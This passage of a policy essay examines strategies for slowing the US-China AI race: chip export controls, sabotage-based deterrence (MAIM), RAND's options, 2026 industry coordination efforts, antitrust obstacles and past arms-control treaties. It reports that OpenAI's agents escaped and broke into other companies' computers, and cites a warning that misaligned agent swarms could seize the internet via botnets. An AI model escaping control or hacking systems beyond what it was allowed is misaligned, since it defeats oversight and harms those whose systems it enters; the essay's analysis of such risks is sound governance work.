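Export controls are meant to lengthen the lead by slowing the rival. The United States introduced sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the controls, describes how American officials first worried about the misuse of AI in general and later focused on China. The controls also bind foreign companies, so they cover much more than American exports. A Chinese developer with too few chips has to choose between training larger models, running experiments and serving customers, and falls behind in at least one.

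Some of the best evidence that export controls hurt Chinese AI companies comes from Chinese executives, who had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In May 2025, Wang Qi of Tencent's cloud business called limited computing resources the most severe problem and expected tighter controls to widen the gap with the United States in the short term.

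Their remarks show that chips are scarce in China, but it is harder to say how many months this has delayed Chinese developers. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, yet its best models are only about six months ahead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that a shortage of capital also holds Chinese developers back, especially start-ups, so the controls don't explain the whole gap. Copying and more efficient use of chips may have hidden part of the controls' effect, and the controls may have mainly limited how many customers Chinese companies can serve.

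Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up in AI. Export controls benefit Anthropic by weakening its Chinese competitors. But Anthropic has also given up revenue over the same issue by refusing to serve companies that are majority-owned from China, wherever they operate.

American policy has not been consistent. In August 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip weakened to comply with earlier rules, in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, for 25%. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100. On the figures in the previous section, China has the equivalent of about 1.8 million H100s and the United States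 about 16 million. A million H200s would reduce the American advantage from nine to one to less than six to one, even if American companies got no fewer chips. China may not want that many, since its government discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025. In June 2026, Feith (2026), arguing for controls before a Senate committee, said the administration's AI policy was at a "hinge point".

The United States can't enforce effective export controls alone, because the supply chain also runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Amodei wants Congress to tighten the American rules and allied democracies to adopt similar ones. This also requires coordination, but coordinating with friendly governments is much easier than reaching a treaty with China.

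The controls may also make a later agreement with China harder. They give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and the more chips it can make, the less the allies can do to limit its supply. They also make it easier for Beijing to see proposals for joint limits as another attempt to hold it back. Amodei's combination of controls and cooperation is still possible, since the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War while also negotiating arms control with it. The controls also protect the computing advantage that, Parrack argues, would let the United States slow down without losing its lead.

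### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a different approach in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It would work like this:

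1. **Detect.** A state learns, through spying for example, that a rival has started a project that could upset the balance of power. The main example is a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement.
2. **Threaten.** It warns the rival to stop and shows that it is serious by climbing an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities.
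3. **Stop.** The rival gives up the project, or the state wrecks it.

If every capable state expects this, none has much reason to start such a project.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal by arguing that states will make such threats whatever anyone recommends, because no power would trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. States also have the means to attack, since frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most developers have weak security, and a powerful state could block chip supplies for months or years. On this view, clearer warnings, gradual escalation and inspections would make a dangerous situation somewhat safer.

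### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the logic in a formula. Let V be what a state gains by disarming its enemy, π the chance that a first strike does so, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking. A first strike is worthwhile only if V is greater than

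(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If a first strike works 90% of the time, the prize must be worth more than about 12 to justify striking. If it works only 10% of the time, the prize must be worth more than 910. Missiles that can survive an attack make a first strike less likely to work, so they keep the peace and make it safe to wait.

In the paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence, waiting is unsafe because a state that loses to an obedient superintelligence cannot retaliate, and if the winner's system is misaligned, the loser suffers the catastrophe too. MAIM is meant to bring the threat forward, to when the other side can still carry it out. It therefore relies on attacking first, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

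Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list the conditions that make nuclear deterrence stable and find most of them missing or doubtful for AI. The table sets their main points beside the answers that Hendrycks and Khoja give:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Problem for AI | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red line** | Everyone recognises a nuclear attack | AI improves gradually, with no obvious point at which to act | Fully automated AI research is a usable line, and vague lines can deter too |
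| **Visibility** | States can see missiles coming | Rivals may hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge them | Agencies already spy on rivals, and there would be months or years to react |
| **Attribution** | The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the attacker | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it |
| **Effect** | Retaliation is almost sure to devastate | Developers can rebuild or move their training | Sabotage is useful even if it only slows and burdens the rival |
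| **Understanding** | Both sides know the rules | Few governments think this way yet | Officials will adapt as they grasp the stakes |

The answer on attribution is good, because a state that builds a dangerous AI has to worry about sabotage no matter who carries it out. The other answers are less convincing.

### Where the threat could fail

The red line of fully automated AI research is already becoming hard to apply. It was clear in 2025 because nobody was near it, but in September 2026 Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Humans still direct the work. If they direct a little less of it each month, a foreign government will struggle to decide when to attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) predicted this difficulty and compared it to an aggressor taking territory in steps too small to justify a war.

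Detection has a circular problem. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but MIRI objects that a state can't threaten to punish something it can't observe until it gets the inspections. It could threaten other targets instead, but that would look like blackmail. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to hasty attacks, but they blame the race rather than MAIM. The danger would exist without MAIM, but it still counts against any plan that depends on governments judging correctly when to attack.

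MIRI thinks sabotage would delay an AI project without ending it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. An AI project that lost 11% of its chips would need about 13.5 months to do 12 months' work. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going at a slower pace.

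*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), points out that a state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its project, which is about as much as it would lose if it were sabotaged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 100, stopping is worth 0, and a sabotaged project is worth −5 because of the wasted effort. The state should carry on unless sabotage has more than a 95% chance of success. If the attacker would also hit other targets and do damage worth 100, a 50% chance is enough to deter. So a threat limited to the project has to be nearly certain to work, while a threat of wider damage can deter with a lower chance of success but brings the two countries much closer to war.

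Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would help even against a rival that refused to stop. The rival would have to spend money on protection, might choose less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. These benefits are real but smaller than the stability that the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests.

A state may also be afraid to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same policy as evidence that vague threats work, since no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But if a vague nuclear threat protects the grid, it might also protect American data centres, in which case China couldn't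 credibly threaten them.

Finally, MAIM depends on AI projects staying easy to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if developers became very hard to hack or sabotage, missiles would be the only way left to stop them, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid some kinds of protection. Yet anyone who hopes to stay ahead wants better security, because a single theft can wipe out a lead. A government could protect its models from thieves and leave its data centres exposed to bombs, but good defences against theft would also keep out many saboteurs. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States rejects MAIM, hides and hardens its projects, and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm coordination on red lines.

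MIRI would keep the deterrent threat but have it triggered much earlier, by making advanced chips or gathering many chips in one place. Other states could then detect a breach more easily and would have longer to respond. But such a regime would also prevent a lot of harmless and useful AI development.

### Keeping the options open

RAND has proposed a strategy called Freedom of Action, which postpones the choice. Clark, in *Import AI 473*, summarises the paper, which compares seven strategies. They include American dominance, building superintelligence jointly with China, a verified worldwide halt, and forcibly preventing foreign projects while halting one's own. The most desperate is to build hardened, self-sufficient settlements so that some people survive if everything else fails. RAND's researchers don't pick a winner, because the best strategy depends on five things that nobody knows:

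| Open question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| **Is dangerous AI close?** | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| **Can people and advanced AI coexist stably?** | Build and use advanced AI | Restrain or suppress it |
| **Can states cooperate on restraint?** | Cooperative strategies are possible | Restraint requires coercion |
| **Can one state gain a decisive lead and keep it?** | Acting alone may make sense | Nobody can dictate terms |
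| **Can governments suppress AI projects?** | Threats of force can work | Determined developers can go on |

In the meantime, the United States would spend money on AI safety, on tracking AI systems and computing power at home and abroad, on technology for verifying agreements, and on emergency plans. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current US policy is closer to putting everything into a faster engine and nothing into brakes or seatbelts.

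The best argument for this spending is that most of it would be worthwhile under several of the strategies. But some options are lost if a government waits. A halt, for example, gets harder to police each year because training a dangerous system takes less computing power. The options also interfere with one another, since preparing for dominance makes rivals less willing to discuss joint development. If restraint turns out to be necessary, the strategy makes coordination more feasible but doesn't remove the need for it.

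Other RAND researchers emphasise resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and propose discouraging conflict by making the AI ecosystem better able to withstand it. This is nearly the reverse of MAIM, which relies on AI projects being easy to sabotage. A country can also make itself more resilient without a rival's agreement. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, the last two of which require a rival's cooperation.

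### Is an unwritten understanding any easier?

A successful MAIM regime would itself be a form of coordination, based on mutual expectations instead of a treaty. The United States and China would both hold back from fully automated AI research, each expecting the other to do the same and to attack a rival that went ahead. They would need to have roughly the same idea of which research would provoke an attack, leave their own projects vulnerable to sabotage, and treat a limited act of sabotage as a warning and not as the start of a war. Two hostile governments would find it hard to reach all these understandings without a written agreement.

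An unwritten understanding does have advantages over a treaty. No legislature has to ratify it, leaders can deny that they have conceded anything, and either side can begin alone. Its great weakness is mistakes. Suppose that each month each government has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that the other has crossed the line. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98¹²⁰ = 91%

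If the monthly chance is 0.1%, it falls to 11%. Not every false alarm would lead to an attack, but a standoff that has to last for years requires very accurate information about what goes on in the other side's data centres. The surest way to get it is to let inspectors in, which is the hardest part of a treaty.

Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this. They say minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, but more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They hope deterrence will hold for some years while states build something better. They think governments won't rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would give them one.

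The other strategies mostly change who has to agree, or when, rather than replace an agreement with China. Export controls need the cooperation of a few allies. Staying ahead needs companies in democratic countries to slow down together, which their governments could require by law. It can succeed without China's agreement only if the safety work takes no longer than the lead lasts and China doesn't attack while it is behind. Both conditions probably hold today for a delay of two or three months. A delay of several years would require either China's consent or a much larger US lead, and a larger lead would give China more reason to attack.

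## What developers achieved when they tried to coordinate in 2026

Even the strategy of staying ahead of China requires the American developers to slow down together, because none of them leads the next by much more than a month. In 2026 they tried to arrange this, mostly in public, so we can compare what they said, promised and did.

| Month | Event | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| **June** | Anthropic says it would expect to pause if its rivals verifiably did | Statement |
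| **June and July** | The US government restricts new models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Act, by government order |
| **July** | OpenAI pauses its own training after its agents escape | Act, by one company |
| **July** | More than 1,200 employees ask for the means to slow AI down | Statement |
| **September** | Dario Amodei calls for pacing and promises to admit outside evaluators | Statement, and a promise by one company |
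| **September** | Six companies sign an accord on controls and audits | Joint promise that nobody can enforce |
| **November** | Anthropic reveals that it has delayed training its next model | Act, by one company |

No two developers announced a binding agreement with each other to slow down.

### A conditional offer and a petition

On 4 June, in an essay on recursive self-improvement called *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic called explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. According to Axios, it was the first frontier developer to do so. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's central offer: "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if its closest rivals verifiably did so too.

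That is how a player in an assurance game would talk. But Anthropic stated only an expectation, not a promise, and attached demanding conditions. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check that the others were complying. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. None of this existed in June, so Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer then.

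Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that some sceptics took the essay for business strategy. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all jumping on a "hype train". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argued instead that Anthropic had understated both the risks and the barriers to controlling them. Anthropic said it would spend the next few months bringing governments, researchers and rival companies together to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical.

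The "Pacing the Frontier" petition appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped. By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Many of the signatories were senior, including Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

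The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they wanted Washington's help in developing them. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of pausing later. The petition is therefore good evidence that people at rival companies share a worry, but weak evidence that they would accept a particular limit.

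OpenAI had meanwhile stopped some work on its own. Altman said the escape forced the company to pause model training, and OpenAI deactivated the unreleased research model involved. Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the level OpenAI's policy calls "critical", at which the company has pledged to halt development until it has better controls. When Nolan wrote, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the incident had reached that level. Such a pledge is hard for rivals to rely on, because the company that made it also decides when it applies.

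### September

On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The first of Amodei's three steps was to admit outside evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. It was the only step Anthropic could take alone, and the company promised to take it. Amodei called it the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. This was progress, because Anthropic's offer in June had depended on verification that did not exist. The new promise was also unconditional, though Amodei wanted governments to require the same of every other frontier company.

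The second step, coordination among companies in democratic countries, depended on rival companies taking part. Amodei asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" their cooperation (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). He thought some conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

Altman promptly backed Amodei's essay, and Karpf noted that Elon Musk also responded favourably. Two days after the essay appeared, Altman said that his company would not hold off until there was a new law or an exemption from antitrust rules. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Lehane saw no need for a waiver, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three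 companies had discussed creating a safety standards body before the essay was published, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

Amodei and Lehane seem to disagree about the waiver, but they may have been talking about different kinds of agreement. Lehane could be right that the existing talks were legal, since companies can agree on how to test their models without limiting what they sell. But an agreement on how fast to improve models would limit what they sell, so Amodei could also be right that pacing would need permission.

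The year's only joint commitment came on 29 September, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
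2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These commitments are useful, and outside auditors could eventually provide some of the verification that a slowdown needs. But the accord creates no legal duties (Trump called it "morally binding") and doesn't limit the pace of AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the solution.

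Basu also mentions that the New York Times reported, on the day of the signing, that people inside OpenAI had warned about safety months before its models started breaking into other companies' computers, and that executives had dismissed the warnings. The kind of internal team the accord requires helps only if executives listen to it.

### The deal to test each other's models

Before the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic had come close to a much more modest, legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported this in September. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, each company would have looked for flaws and dangers only in models the other was already selling, through the same kind of connection that customers use. Both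 companies promised not to keep each other's data.

Lawyers for OpenAI and Anthropic got as far as contracts for testing each other's AI, but the companies dropped the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan (2026) suggests some possible reasons in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors that relies on second-hand accounts. A tester would learn where a rival's model fails and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy. If a company sold a model after a rival had warned it in writing, the warning would also be evidence for anyone who later sued. Musk, who proposed something similar, said that the liability "would be enormous".

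The first two reasons do not fit the reported terms well. Any paying customer can already question a released model, and anyone who wanted to copy one could open an account. Liability is a better explanation, because a company that signs up for warnings takes on a legal risk that a company outside the scheme avoids. Each might therefore prefer that the other go first. If that was the problem, a law requiring every developer to accept such tests would solve it.

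Whatever the reason, this failure is more troubling than the lack of a pause. The deal would have slowed nobody down, and it needed only two companies in the same country. Much of it was also public already, since each company sold the models in question. If they can't finish an agreement like this, it is doubtful that they could keep one that slows them down. But this is a single case, and they dropped the deal before the escape of OpenAI's agents alarmed the industry.

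### Why a pause might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause looks a lot like one, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

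Felstead shows that the legal risk depends on the design. He considers several versions of *Coordinated Pausing*, the scheme in which a failed safety test leads all developers to pause related work:

| Design | Antitrust risk | Effect on a race |
|---|---|---|
| **Each company decides for itself, under public pressure** | Low, because there is no agreement | Small, because nobody can count on the others |
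| **Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses** | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still holds back another's products | Larger, if the auditor is reliable |
| **The companies sign a pausing agreement** | High, because a court may condemn it per se | Largest, if they can verify it |

Firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating would help make a pause work, but they would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement.

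Even under the rule of reason, developers might not be able to defend an agreement by arguing that it improves safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, since most of the victims would not be customers of any developer. But a company's lawyers would still have to expect years of litigation, class actions, suits by state attorneys general and triple damages.

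A company of Anthropic's size could afford the antitrust damages for a slowdown that it believed was preventing a disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court found that a year's slowdown had cost ten million subscribers $5 a month each. Antitrust law would triple the $600 million in damages to $1.8 billion, which is less than 0.1% of the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic reportedly had in mind for its stock market listing. An injunction would be a bigger obstacle because it could end the slowdown. The Sherman Act also allows criminal charges.

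Four consumers filed the first lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in northern California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company) of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. Their complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

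There seem to be no reports of a ruling so far, and cases like this often take years. The companies' obvious defence is that they never agreed on anything and each spoke for itself. That defence looks good on the public evidence, since nobody named a speed, a date or a penalty. But using it would also mean admitting that the September statements coordinated very little. A company that wants to keep the defence available also has a reason not to turn the statements into anything firmer, so the lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if the consumers lose.

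AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By calling the bid "moat-digging", the administration accused the companies of using safety to keep competitors out. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either. He would like regulators to say when a safety agreement gets the more lenient test, and he thinks a law requiring a pause would be the cleanest solution, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

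### What Anthropic did alone

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei listed steps Anthropic had taken without waiting for others. The outside evaluators had started work. The company had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

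Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead over its rivals is around a month, as the thin evidence suggests, a six-week delay could erase that lead. The actual setback is probably smaller, because researchers can do other useful work while they wait. Outsiders can't tell when pretraining would otherwise have begun, though the evaluators inside Anthropic might.

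Even so, the delay counts against the common claim that no company can realistically slow down alone. Anthropic did so within weeks of its stock market debut, when investors were watching closely. A long enough delay would presumably be unsustainable, but nobody knows how long that is.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, about four to six times as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition holds Anthropic back, although it may also want to try a short wait before a long one.

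These are completed actions, or at least promises with specific numbers, so they are better evidence than anything in the petition. But they are one company's choices, and it can reverse them. Rivals have no particular reason to match them, except for the pressure from recruits and customers that Amodei's "race to the top" depends on.

### Letting the law do it

A law could replace an agreement among American companies, since it would bind them all whether or not they trusted one another. It would also remove most of the antitrust problem.

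The US government showed in the summer that it can act quickly. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after officials found that the model had similar capabilities. The government did this without asking the companies to agree on anything, even though the president opposes new AI rules.

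It is a poor model for pacing, though. Nolan describes the restrictions as selective, with few rules and little transparency. They also limited who could use the models but, as far as is known, not how fast the companies trained new ones. Because the government dealt with one company at a time, OpenAI could keep selling its models while Anthropic's best ones were offline. A rule that applied to every company from the same day would avoid that unfairness.

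California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models' capabilities and risks, according to Amodei's policy proposals from June. These rules apply generally, so no company had to persuade its competitors to follow them.

Congress had three larger proposals before it in early December, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they could replace an agreement on pace:

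- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies could still compete by doing less safety work, up to the point where the government blocked a model.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That removes the advantage of rushing an unsafe product to market. It would do less about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside companies before any release.
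- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly do what the companies said in September they wanted to do together. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If it passed in the spring of 2027, they would start in the autumn of 2028, about a year after the period in which Amodei feared a swarm could take over the internet.

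Federal legislation may not pass at all. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that it has largely stalled because Republicans have followed Trump in resisting it. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to act, but the president can veto a bill.

The companies' influence on these laws is mixed. They ask for regulation, but they also want federal law to override state laws (preemption). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal set out preemption much more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors on which its safety rules would depend. Anthropic also went too far on preemption. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese report that reproduces his post, Amodei admitted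 on 7 December that the preemption clause in a leaked Anthropic text was too broad and that the text should not have looked like a finished bill. He promised that Anthropic would support mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, waiting periods and the power to delay dangerous models, with federal law mainly as a minimum that states could exceed.

### The charge of self-interest

Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to his commercial ambitions. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Requiring every company to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs would cost its competitors more than it costs Anthropic. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, makes a related complaint from the right, that Amodei keeps asking the government to impose his own rules on everyone.

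This is a fair reason to examine the details, but a rule can benefit Anthropic and still make AI safer. A testing regime that only large companies can afford would keep some competitors out, and in most of the race models, fewer competitors mean less danger. It would also give the remaining companies more power. The 60-to-90-day wait is harder to explain as a trick, because Anthropic doesn't yet meet that standard.

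Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is more specific. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose its fraud. He also notes that supervisors in banks have power only because the law puts them there. METR, one of the evaluators Amodei had in mind, has so far been willing to criticise Anthropic in public, most bluntly in its October review. But Anthropic decided how much METR could publish, which supports Karpf's point that evaluators need legal authority. Amodei also wants the law to require embedded evaluators, and he and Karpf disagree mainly about who should write the rules.

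Another common charge is that the companies asked to be stopped instead of stopping. After an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, it attracted tens of thousands of signatures and, as Felstead recalls, no developer paused. The 2026 petition came from the developers' own staff, who could have started at home. Karpf remarks that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. (Altman did delay OpenAI's listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.)

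Anthropic responds that if it paused alone, another company would become the front runner. That is probably true of a long pause. Someone who prefers joint restraint to a race can also ask for a law while racing without contradicting themselves. Amodei opposes a full pause, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Competition is a much weaker reason for not taking small steps. A company could test a rival's released models, give evaluators access, and wait two weeks before using a new model for research without losing its place in the race. Anthropic took two of these steps by itself. Competition therefore doesn't excuse a company that has taken none of them.

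### How hard was it?

American developers readily agreed in public that AI should slow down. They needed a president's involvement to agree on controls and audits, and nobody can enforce the resulting text. They did not agree on a pace for AI development.

Developers may still be able to reach such an agreement. The two clearest obstacles were a law that may forbid it and an administration that refused an exemption, and Congress could remove both with a single act. The year provides almost no evidence about the temptation to cheat, the obstacle that game theorists emphasise, because no agreement got far enough for anyone to break it. The abandoned testing deal is the closest to a case of companies being unwilling to coordinate, but they may have had legal reasons for that too. Six months is also a short time to negotiate anything this complicated.

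For the same reasons, the companies' record is weak evidence of whether the United States and China could reach a deal. Coordination is easier for companies in that they share a government that can order them all to slow down and punish those that don't. But no antitrust law stops the two countries' leaders from agreeing, and their governments have already set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

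The domestic failure matters for a deal with China because the US government can't credibly promise Beijing that American companies will slow down unless it has the legal power to make them and a way to check that they have. A law that placed evaluators inside the companies and limited the pace of development would provide both, and Congress could pass it without waiting for China.

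## What rival states have managed to agree

Congress can bind American companies, but a slowdown lasting years would also need China's consent. Rival states have sometimes agreed to limit a dangerous technology, even during the Cold War. Four treaties give a rough idea of how long it takes to reach such agreements, how the parties verify compliance and whether they keep their word.

### Four treaties

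| | Parties | From first proposal to force | Means of checking | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty** | About 190 states, five of which may keep nuclear weapons | 11 years (1958–1970) | International inspectors | Good, with a few serious violations |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Nearly 190 states | 7 years (1968–1975) | None | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
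| **INF Treaty** | The United States and the Soviet Union | 7 years (1981–1988) | Inspectors at missile bases and factories | Good at first, but the treaty collapsed in 2019 |
| **Montreal Protocol** | Every state | 6 years (1983–1989) | National reports, and measurements of the air | Very good |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgment. Each marks the first proposal that resembled the final treaty, such as Ireland's 1958 call to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If an AI treaty took as long as these did, counting from MIRI's 2025 draft, it would enter into force between 2031 and 2036, later than the deal in *AI 2040*, which comes in 2029.

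Most of those years passed before both sides wanted a deal. Soviet negotiators walked out of the INF talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983 and stayed away for more than a year. In February 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, dropped his main condition, and he and President Reagan signed the treaty that December.

All four are treaties that states concluded, so they make agreement look easier than it is. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and destroy its bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it and several have not.

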